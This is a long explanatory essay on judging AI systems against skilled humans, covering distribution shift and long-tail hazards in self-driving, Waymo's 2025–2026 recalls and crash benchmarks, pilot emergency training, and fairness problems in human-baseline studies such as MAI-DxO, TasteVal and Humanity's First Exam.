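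The AMIE study offers some evidence, because its patients were seeking care for themselves. Fewer than half felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Brodeur and colleagues report that trust was consistently lower than among the actors in earlier studies, who were not sharing their own medical information. Patients also tended to rate AMIE's empathy and its handling of their concerns lower than actors had. Physicians rated the conversations more highly than those in an earlier simulated study, so the conversations don't seem to have been worse. But the studies used different versions of AMIE as well as different people, so the higher stakes may explain only part of the difference.

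Two of the real patients also turned out to want to discuss something other than the complaint on file, and the researchers had to exclude them because one concern involved pregnancy and the other mental health. A simulated patient hides a fact only if it is instructed to.

The patients knew that a physician was watching, which may have changed their behaviour too. Brodeur and colleagues think it probably made them less likely to challenge AMIE with things they had read online. Such challenges can make a language model's advice less safe.

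## Rare situations and changes from the training conditions

Two AMIE patients had a real concern that differed from the one on file, which is a small example of distribution shift between training and use. Distribution shift takes three forms. In the table, p(x) is the probability of situation x in training and q(x) is its probability in use.

| Form of shift | Exact condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
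| Familiar situations in new proportions | q(x) differs from p(x), but p(x) > 0 wherever q(x) > 0, and the right responses stay the same | A driverless car moves from a dry city to a rainy one, after some training in rain |
| Same input, different right response | Some x occurs in both settings but calls for a different response in use | A car meets a red light in New York City, where turning right on red is generally illegal, after training in places that allow it |
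| Situations absent from training | q(x) > 0 for some x where p(x) = 0 | A pilot or a policy faces a missile that nobody knew existed |

A change in how often situations occur is the easiest to correct. If construction zones make up 1% of training situations but 5% of those in use, a developer can count each construction-zone example in training five times as heavily. When the right response has changed, this reweighting doesn't help, and the developer has to retrain the policy on the new responses or give it another input, such as the name of the city. In a situation absent from training, the policy will still produce some action, but nothing in its training has tested whether that action is good.

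Whether a situation counts as absent from training depends on how finely we describe it. No two camera images are identical, so in one sense every situation a self-driving car meets is new. The important question is whether the car's learned behaviour also works in the new situation.

### A limit on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, set a limit on how often a learned rule can go wrong after a shift. In its basic form, the limit is:

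ε_use(h) ≤ ε_train(h) + ½d + λ

Here h is the learned rule, ε_train(h) is its error rate across the training situations, and ε_use(h) is its error rate in use. The distance d measures how much the two settings differ, based on the rules the learner could have chosen. Any two of these rules may disagree with each other more often in one setting than in the other, and ½d is the largest such difference for any pair. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of training and in-use error rates that any one of these rules achieves.

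Suppose a learned rule is wrong in 1% of training situations. Two of the possible rules disagree in 2% of training situations and 10% of situations in use, and no other pair has a larger gap between the two rates, so ½d is 8%. The best single rule is wrong 0.5% of the time in each setting, so λ is 0.5% + 0.5% = 1%. The learned rule can then be wrong in at most 1% + 8% + 1% = 10% of situations in use. The formula covers the worst case, so the actual error rate may be much lower.

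A developer can estimate d from recordings of both settings, without anyone marking the right responses. But λ depends on which responses are right in use, which the developer usually doesn't know. Ben-David and colleagues assume that some rule does well in both settings, but such a rule may not exist if the same input calls for opposite responses in the two settings. In lecture notes, Tian (2024) gives a related limit with separate terms for changes in how often situations occur (covariate shift) and changes in the right responses (posterior drift).

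The limit is also of little help with rare dangers because it applies to the average error. Suppose that one situation in a million is new and everything else stays the same. The new situation can raise ½d and λ by at most one in a million each, so the limit on the error rate barely changes. But the policy may fail every time it meets the new situation, and the failure may kill someone. A fatal mistake has the same weight in the formula as any other. The formula also leaves out how one decision affects later ones, such as when a car takes the wrong lane and then faces different situations.

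### The arithmetic of the long tail

An edge case is a rare situation that requires behaviour a system does not learn from common ones. Each may be very unlikely, but there can be so many kinds that a large fleet encounters some of them all the time. Engineers call this the long tail, after the shape of a graph with a few common events at one end and a long run of rare ones at the other.

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of hazard, and a car meets each kind once per billion miles on average. Together they produce one hazard every 100,000 miles. After 200 million miles, roughly the total that Waymo reported in February 2026, the fleet has met each kind an average of 0.2 times. The probability that it has never met a particular kind is:

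e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82

The fleet has therefore not yet encountered about 8,200 of the 10,000 kinds. If it drives 2 million miles a week, it will encounter about 20 hazards a week, and about 16 will be of kinds it hasn't encountered before. The next table continues the example at the same weekly mileage.

| Total miles | Further years of driving | Kinds never met | Hazards of a new kind each week |
|---|---|---|---|
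| 200 million | 0 | 82% | 16 |
| 500 million | 3 | 61% | 12 |
| 1 billion | 8 | 37% | 7 |
| 3 billion | 27 | 5% | 1 |

The number of kinds of hazard matters far more than the number of hazards. If the 20 hazards a week were of only ten kinds, the fleet would have met each kind about 200 times in its first 200 million miles, and its engineers would know them all well.

A developer can estimate how often new kinds of hazard will turn up, even though it can't count the kinds it has never met. Using a method from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, it divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of hazards seen. In the example, the fleet has met 2,000 hazards, and about 1,640 kinds have appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next hazard will be a new kind is 0.82. A company that published this ratio for its fleet would give the public a better measure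 of how much is left to learn than total mileage does.

Philip Koopman, a critic of simulated driving tests, argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that if real surprises follow a heavy-tailed distribution, developers may be unable to make a car safe by driving it until it fails, fixing the failure and driving on. In his example, engineers who perfectly fixed each kind of hazard after first encountering it would have dealt with only 18% of the kinds after 200 million miles. His later essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares severe crashes to a lottery's grand prize, which is the outcome people care about most but will probably be missing from a sample of tickets.

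The example may overstate the problem, because it assumes that a fleet learns nothing about one kind of hazard from another. A ladder, a mattress and a fallen tree in the road all call for braking or steering round them, so a car that handles two of them will probably handle the third. Koopman also expects it to help if developers generalise from recorded drives to whole classes of unusual situations. The difficulty therefore depends on how many different *responses* a car needs, which nobody knows. A car also cannot simply stop whenever it is unsure, since a stationary car in a freeway lane is a hazard too.

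### Repeating rare events

A simulator's ability to repeat events is most useful for rare ones. The fleet in the example would need about 9,600 years to meet every kind of hazard a thousand times. If each simulated encounter lasted 30 seconds, a simulator could run a thousand encounters with each of the 10,000 kinds in about 83,000 simulated hours. At the rate Lingemann gave for Centaur, that would take six hours. A policy can learn things from an hour of well-chosen emergencies that it would never learn from thousands of hours on quiet roads, so a simulated hour can be worth more than an operational one.

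Rare events also make testing slow. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once in every million simulated drives, and the car under test crashes in 10% of those cases. The true crash rate is one in ten million drives, so engineers would need about a billion drives to see 100 crashes. They can get there faster by making the dangerous event common and then correcting for having done so:

estimated crash rate = average of (1 if the drive ends in a crash, otherwise 0) × (real probability of the drive ÷ its probability in the test)

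If the other driver cuts in on half of the test drives, the car crashes on 5% of all test drives, so 2,000 drives produce about 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.000001 ÷ 0.5, or two in a million. Averaging these weights over all 2,000 drives gives the correct crash rate, one in ten million, with 500,000 times fewer drives.

In real traffic, a crash may depend on what several drivers do over many seconds, and there are too many possible combinations to list. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature*, trained the simulated surrounding traffic to find dangerous combinations. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggled because almost every moment of driving contains no useful information about crashes. The researchers removed those moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together.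 The simulated drivers learned when to make a hostile manoeuvre and which one to make, and weighting the results kept the estimated crash rate unbiased.

They tested the method on a real self-driving car, on highway and urban test tracks, by adding simulated traffic to what the car's software perceived. The method measured the car's safety 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would have. This is a strong result for simulation, since the car, its controls and the road were all real.

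The weights require a good estimate of how often real drivers make each manoeuvre. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* by training a traffic model on recorded vehicle paths and adjusting it until its crashes and near misses matched real ones in frequency and type. Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that the shortage of dangerous events makes driving software harder to train as well as to test. The shortage worsens as cars improve, because safer cars produce fewer failures to learn from.

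A simulator can repeat an event only after a person or model has produced it. Feng and colleagues recombined manoeuvres that real drivers make, so their method would not have generated a flood or a policeman waving traffic through a red light. Defenders of simulation can answer that generative models have removed much of this limit. Waymo's World Model, for instance, can produce scenes that no fleet has recorded.

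That answer is reasonable for training. A car that has practised avoiding a simulated elephant is probably better prepared for a loose horse, even if the elephant moves unrealistically. The answer is weaker as an argument about measured safety, because nobody knows how often to expect an event that has never happened, and engineers need that frequency to weight the result. Somebody also has to think of requesting an elephant, because scenes the model generates at random will reflect the videos it learned from.

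### Waymo's recalls, 2025–2026

Waymo has the largest public record of a driverless fleet encountering unusual situations. Much of it is in its recall reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo owns its robotaxis, so a recall usually means updating their software or restricting where they drive.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the first of these problems to a Waymo software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software wrongly classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and they drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo noticed the first case on 22 September through its own monitoring. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, and Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected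 cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations from this behaviour and no collisions.

Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. Waymo declined because it believed its software fix was sufficient, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported in December. But its cars kept passing school buses illegally. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, two months after the fix.

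In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the recorded incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If so, later changes may have ended the problem, and the inquiry should show why the first fix was not enough.

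On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car's software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going. Waymo restricted driving that day at times and places with a high risk of flooding, and later recalled 3,791 vehicles while it worked on a permanent fix. The company told the Los Angeles Times that it had "identified an area of improvement" for flooded lanes on faster roads (*Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*).

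The restrictions did not fully solve the problem. SFist (2026) reported that in May Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas.

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to software that sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

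Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo car that month when it drove through a construction zone with police behind it. He told CBS News that the car sped up despite the signs and lights, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

Waymo took its cars off the freeways and recalled 3,871 of them. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June, but Bay Area service resumed only around the end of July (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

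The same kind of failure happened again between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo's cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents. On 6 November Waymo changed its operating limits to keep cars away from closed lanes, but three days later three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Another car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

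On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo also stopped freeway trips in its other markets. It said the incidents in closed lanes had caused no collisions or injuries, and that it would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

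On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned the closed lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other concerned police hand signals and followed a crash on 8 May. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a Waymo car stopped at an intersection when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a report that seems to describe the same event, which puts the car's speed at 8 mph and records no injuries.

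The hand-signal crash shows that the same view can call for different responses. A car may usually enter a clear intersection, but not if an officer has just told it to wait. Waymo finished installing an update for this on 6 November, too recently to judge whether it works. A spokesperson told Engadget that the two recalls were "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). Waymo also points to its low rate of injury crashes compared with human drivers.

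Most of these failures involved hazards that engineers already know about, such as school buses, floods and roadworks, so they don't fit the picture of thousands of unknown hazards. In San Antonio the software detected the water, and with the school buses it had already stopped or begun to slow down. In both cases the mistake came afterwards, when it weighed one rule against another. The recall reports do not attribute any of the failures to simulation.

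The recurring failures suggest that a label such as "construction zone" covers many situations, and that a fix for some can leave others unsolved. The failures were also rare. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, so the 11 closed-lane entries in 40 days come to roughly one per 260,000 trips. The rate per freeway trip must have been higher, since many trips don't use a freeway, but a test programme of a few thousand freeway trips could still easily have missed the problem.

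### How experts handle unfamiliar emergencies

People get some of these situations wrong too. More than half of flood-related drownings in the United States happen after someone drives into dangerous water, according to the US National Weather Service. But most drivers have no special training, so it is fairer to compare an expert system with people who have practised for emergencies.

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies in a simulator: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Every pilot had practised all three many times. When the emergencies occurred as they had in training, the pilots responded correctly and in similar ways. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. The pilots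 had learned how to respond to an emergency once they had identified it, but had much less practice at identifying one.

So human experts also suffer from distribution shift, and even a change of timing can cause it. Varied practice may help. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman and colleagues (2018) had ten pilots practise handling faults in a varied and unpredictable order, while another ten practised the same responses in a predictable order. The first group did better in a later test that included a surprise. This training resembles domain randomisation, though people seem to benefit from a handful of variations, while a policy may need millions.

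Deep expertise can also keep people from seeing a better solution. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, gave chess players positions with a well-known winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. Many experts found the familiar sequence and then missed the shorter one. This effect lowered their performance to that of players three standard deviations weaker. It was smaller in the strongest players, so more expertise eventually made people more flexible.

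Two airline accidents show how much outcomes can differ when pilots face a situation they haven't trained for. In 1989 an engine on United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems. The pilots lost their normal flight controls and had no procedure for this. With help from an instructor who was aboard as a passenger, the crew worked out how to steer by changing the power of the two remaining engines. They reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing. Investigators later had other pilots try the same thing in a simulator, and concluded that no training could have made a safe landing likely.

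In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The sensors were working again within about a minute, but by then a co-pilot had pulled the nose up and the aircraft was heading into a stall. The crew never recovered from it, and all 228 people on board died. The three pilots had more than 20,000 flight hours between them, four times the career total that Lingemann gave for an experienced fighter pilot. French investigators found that the crew never recognised the stall, and that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

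The United crew faced the more unusual problem, but they had 44 minutes and four experienced people in the cockpit. They could reason from what they knew about how engine power affects an aircraft, try something and watch the result. The Air France crew had less than four and a half minutes, at night, with contradictory warnings. An expert's general knowledge is an advantage in situations nobody has practised, but it takes time to use, and many emergencies in the air or on the road leave only seconds.

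## What it takes to show that an AI outperforms a skilled human

The time available mattered a great deal in the two airline accidents, and a time limit could also decide a contest between pilots and software. So a claim that an AI system outperforms a skilled human is incomplete until we know which humans it was compared with, what task both sides did, what time, information and tools they had, how the organisers scored them, and whether the score describes average or worst performance.

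### Choosing the people and the questions

An AI system can look impressive because the people in the comparison did badly. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, gives the example of a 2023 study that gave ChatGPT 195 medical questions from Reddit, an online forum. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, but only 22% of the answers doctors had posted. The doctors were replying to strangers, presumably in their spare time, so the study is weak evidence about how well they answer their own patients.

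Tests of game-playing AI compare it with a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same task, but the people used vary widely. According to *VISTA* (2026), the baseline for ARC-AGI-3 comes from 486 members of the public with no special training. GameWorld used two computer science graduate students, one of whom had practised the controls. AI GameStore recruited 106 people online and gave them two minutes per game. An AI that beats these baselines has mostly beaten newcomers. The ARC-AGI-3 baseline also counts only the people who finished each level, so it describes successful newcomers better than typical ones.

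The AI and the people it is compared with need to answer the same questions. On *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% on questions such as which object is closer to another, and people scored 87.2%. On questions about how many objects lie within some distance, the model scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. But the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so part of the gap could come from one side getting easier questions.

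### Performance and competence

A low score can reflect a lack of ability or an obstacle to showing it. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) takes this distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology. Competence is the knowledge a person or machine has, and performance is what they do when tested. For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that they know unsupported objects should fall, and that they drop toys because they can't control their hands well.

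Firestone proposes three ways to remove such obstacles from comparisons with machines:

- Limit the machine as people are limited. Tiny changes to a picture can make image-recognition software mistake a cat for a dog, though people see no difference. When researchers made the software look through a model of the human retina, they had to change the picture so much that people who saw it briefly mistook the cat for a dog as well.
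- Limit people as the machine is limited. Some software labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but it had to pick from a fixed list of labels. People who had to pick from a similar list chose the software's label more often than chance would predict.
- Fit the task to each side. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a certain size, and then they suddenly fail. Software seemed to decline gradually, but only because researchers had chosen the patches that worked best for people. With patches chosen for the software, it failed suddenly too.

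Some differences between people and AI systems remain even when both have the same answers to choose from. Firestone describes nine image-recognition networks that could hardly tell whether two shapes were the same or different, a task people find trivial.

Firestone asks whether machines and people have similar underlying abilities. But a buyer who needs to know which will do a job better should remove from the comparison only the advantages that would disappear on the job. Swift, the racing drone, reacted faster than its opponents on a real track, so a buyer would have no reason to slow it down to make the race fairer.

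*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance in human and machine learning comparison studies* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) offers three principles for these tests. Researchers should design the test around the differences between human and machine thinking, so that people don't lose points for tiredness or poor memory unless the test is meant to measure them. They should give both sides the same trials, or at least trials of matching type and difficulty. They should also follow good practice in psychology, which includes recruiting enough people from outside the research team, trying the test out first and reporting how much people's results varied.

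One experiment applied the principles to learning a new category from a single picture. It compared an image-recognition program with 134 people recruited online, using computer-generated objects that resembled nothing in real life so that nobody could rely on outside knowledge. Five categories had five example pictures each, and a sixth had only one. The people also saw blurred reminders of the examples, because the experiment was not meant to test memory.

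| Trials | Examples of the category | Program's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | 92.7% | 94.6% |
| Easy | 1 | 54.4% | 95.8% |
| Hard | 5 | 79.6% | 71.9% |
| Hard | 1 | 36.7% | 70.4% |

On the hard trials, the program beat people by 8 percentage points when it had five examples and lost by 34 when it had one. A developer who published only the first result could truthfully report that the program outperformed people.

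*Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines, and uses it to review 115 baselines from tests of large AI models. Most of the comparisons are not very trustworthy, according to its lay summary. Many involve too few people, and in others the people and the AI systems are really doing different tasks. Cowley and colleagues mention a claim, based on a single human annotator, that software had surpassed humans at classifying images.

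A separate reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), covers tests of AI models in chemistry and biology. It asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developer recruited them. It also asks them to describe the resources these people could use and any differences between the human and AI tests. Developers without a human baseline are asked to explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical. These details let readers judge whether a comparison was fair, but reporting them doesn't make it fair.

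### Dogfights in 2020 and 2026

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020. Software from eight teams flew simulated F-16s in close-range fights with guns only. The winner, built by the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none.

The pilot wore a virtual-reality headset and had to keep his opponent in sight, while the software received exact data on both aircraft from the simulator. The software could not die in a collision, and it relied heavily on head-on gun attacks, which air forces forbid in training because the aircraft might collide.

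Some of these advantages would carry over to a real fight. Software can react quickly and aim precisely, and an aircraft without a crew can take more risks. But no real aircraft always knows exactly where its enemy is. The 5–0 result is good evidence that software with perfect information could outfly an expert, but much weaker evidence that it could do so when it has to find the enemy with real sensors.

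Helsing held its contest in September 2026, at a demonstration in Munich for Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister. Centaur controlled a simulated version of an unmanned jet that Helsing is developing and hopes to fly for the first time in 2027. Its opponents were a former Mexican air force pilot and a former German military pilot with long experience as a test pilot. Both lost several times, dpa-AFX reported.

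That account omits what information and controls each side had, how many fights took place, which aircraft the pilots flew and how long they had practised in the simulator. Any of these could have decided the result. A pilot at a desk may see much less than one in a cockpit, and an unmanned jet can make turns that would knock a person unconscious. If the pilots flew an ordinary fighter, Centaur may have won partly because it had the better aircraft.

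The result is still consistent with real progress. Nilsson rated Centaur equal to human pilots in May 2025, and sixteen months is a long time for a program that trains a new version every week. But the two contests may have differed in their aircraft, rules and pilots, so comparing them doesn't show how much Centaur improved. Helsing could answer most of these doubts by publishing the full record of a series in which both sides saw only what their aircraft's sensors detected.

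### Twenty-one doctors without a search engine

Microsoft documented its comparison with doctors far more fully. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive puzzles. Each begins with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI system then asks questions and orders tests, and a language model with the full case file reveals only the information requested. A second language model marks the final diagnosis against the published one.

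Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, makes one language model play all five doctors on a panel. One member ranks the possible diagnoses, another looks for evidence against the leading one, and a third objects to expensive tests that would reveal little. Microsoft compared this system with 21 human doctors who had a median of 12 years' experience.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests per case |
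|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 model on its own | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, lower-cost setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the lead over the doctors came from o3 itself. The simulated panel mainly made its diagnoses cheaper.

The researchers told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. This was reasonable, because the cases are online and a search could have turned up the answers, but doctors normally look things up and consult colleagues. All 21 doctors were generalists, who might have referred many of these patients to a specialist. They worked through a text chat and were told to finish as many cases as they could. They had no time limit but spent an average of only 11.8 minutes on each case.

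These conditions probably lowered the doctors' scores a good deal, but they may not explain a gap of 60 percentage points. The best of the 21 doctors scored 41%, below the 49.3% that GPT-4o, an older model, scored on its own. The comparison also put the AI systems at a disadvantage, because their scores cover all 304 cases, while the doctors attempted only the 56 most recent, on which the AI systems tended to do better. Most of those 56 cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the better results.

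The study therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that MAI-DxO solves rare and puzzling cases better than generalists working alone from memory. None of the patients was healthy, so the researchers could not measure how often the system would find a disease that wasn't there. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients, 10 of whom have a rare disease. A system that catches 80% of them and wrongly suspects the disease in 5% of the others would flag about 58 patients, about 50 of them wrongly. MAI-DxO may do much better than this hypothetical system.

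Nori and colleagues ask whether an AI system should be compared with one doctor or with a whole hospital of generalists and specialists. A hospital could also compare its doctors' results with and without the system. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to do more testing of people and AI together. They cite a study in which making an AI system more accurate on its own could make it less useful to the people working with it, because its behaviour became harder for them to predict. They accept that a self-driving car also needs testing by itself.

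### Waymo's crashes and the average driver's

Waymo has the best evidence among the companies compared here because its results come from real journeys on public roads. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven about 271 million miles with nobody behind the wheel in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, according to Waymo's totals for each city. Waymo calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death (55 fewer) and 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle (357 fewer) than average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

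The number of crashes behind these percentages follows from a division:

crashes expected from human drivers = crashes avoided ÷ percentage reduction = 55 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 58

Average drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes, and Waymo's cars had about 3. For airbag crashes, the figures are roughly 435 and 78.

Waymo's lead over human drivers in injury crashes has lasted through a thirtyfold increase in mileage. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo studied the company's first 7.14 million driverless miles, up to October 2023, and found 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 85% below the human rate of 2.80. Waymo (2026) reported a reduction of 82% across 220 million miles, up to March 2026.

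Waymo compares its cars with people driving in the same areas over the same period. It counts every crash, even when another driver hits a Waymo car from behind, so nobody has to decide who was at fault. Serious injuries and airbag deployments are also good measures because they are hard to overlook. People often don't report minor bumps to the police, whereas Waymo has to report its crashes to the federal government, so comparing minor bumps would make human drivers look safer than they are.

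Some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, and Waymo's cars don't spread their miles across the city as human drivers do. Waymo adjusts for this with what it calls a dynamic benchmark. In simplified form, the calculation is:

benchmark crash rate = sum over all areas of (share of Waymo's miles in the area × human crash rate in the area)

In a hypothetical city, human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles downtown and one per million in the suburbs. If they drive 20% of their miles downtown, their overall rate is 1.6. If Waymo drives 70% of its miles downtown, the fair benchmark is the human rate for that mix of streets, 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1. A Waymo rate of 1.5 would be less than half that benchmark, but an unadjusted comparison with the citywide rate of 1.6 would understate the AI's performance by making it look hardly better than human drivers.

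Outsiders can check much of this work. Waymo (2025) offers downloadable data that include its miles in each location, a list of crashes with their federal identifiers, and the benchmark figures. Quartz (2026) reports that some of Waymo's research has also passed peer review, including a collaboration with the insurance company Swiss Re.

Quartz also reports that critics point out the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has already mapped. Waymo has described its human benchmarks as covering surface streets, so they don't show how its cars compare with people on freeways. California banned the cars from freeways in November because of their behaviour in construction zones. Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car on the road, which may account for some of the difference. Even 271 million miles are too few to show how the cars compare with human drivers on deaths, which are much rarer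 than serious injuries.

The benchmark is the average of all human driving, including by people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. That is the right comparison for a city deciding whether it wants robotaxis to replace ordinary traffic, but it does not show that Waymo outperforms a *skilled* driver. Still, if a group of careful professionals had only a fifth as many serious crashes as the average driver, they would have had about 12 over this distance, compared with about 3 for Waymo.

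### The same budget for experts and models

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) went further than most studies to give people and AI models equal conditions. It tested how well each side designs experiments in AI research and learns from the results. The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. For each of eight tasks, the expert or model described an experiment, and the same AI coding agent wrote the code and ran it, so programming skill hardly mattered. Each attempt could last up to 120 hours and use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip. The experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the subject before they began.

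The main score compares how much computing each side needed:

compute multiplier = computing the expert needs to reach a score ÷ computing the model needs to reach the same score

If the expert needs 40 hours on the chip and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between tasks, but all of it is above 1, the experts' level. Fable 5.1, tested on seven of the tasks, scored 1.68 with an interval from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may be no better than the experts.

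The comparison favored the experts in one respect. At least two experts attempted each task, three on average, and only the best attempt counted, while each model's score averaged up to six runs per task. The best of three attempts by equally good people will, on average, beat 75% of such attempts. A run of Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and an expert's attempt cost $9,123, including salary, so the model could have made 32 attempts for the same money.

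Other conditions helped the models. Both sides could check their progress against a quick and reliable score, which researchers seldom have in real work. Jaffe and Sherburn removed this score from four of the tasks and retested an earlier model, Opus 5.0. Its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts did not attempt these harder versions and might have done worse on them too. The experts also could not use AI to help design experiments, as many researchers now would.

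The experts were still better than Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was real. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, while the best experts began by repeating the same experiment to measure how much scores varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation.

How fast the models are catching up depends on the measure. The leading models' compute multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts', regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only about every 15 months since 2023. A company short of computing power would care more about the first trend, and one that wants the best possible result about the second.

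### Best performance and reliable performance

An average score doesn't show how consistently a system succeeds. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture of coffee mugs. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the models answered them repeatedly.

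The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. They passed every family of questions when one success was enough, but an average of 85.8% of families when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants.

The same single-try score can come from very different patterns of error. The table shows two imaginary models that both score 97%.

| Pattern of errors | Right on a single try | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all four tries |
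|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same 3% of questions | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Has a 3% chance of failing any question, each time | 97% | over 99.99% | 89% |

The leading models are closer to the second pattern. They can answer nearly any question, but they don't get it right every time. In Firestone's terms, their competence exceeds their performance. A person who reads every answer can catch occasional errors, but the errors add up when a model works alone. With a 3% chance of error at each step, a model would complete 20 steps without a mistake only about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰).

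The exam probably exaggerates how often models fail at everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. The models are also improving quickly, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over six months. People make careless mistakes too, so a fair comparison would require the same repeated success from them.

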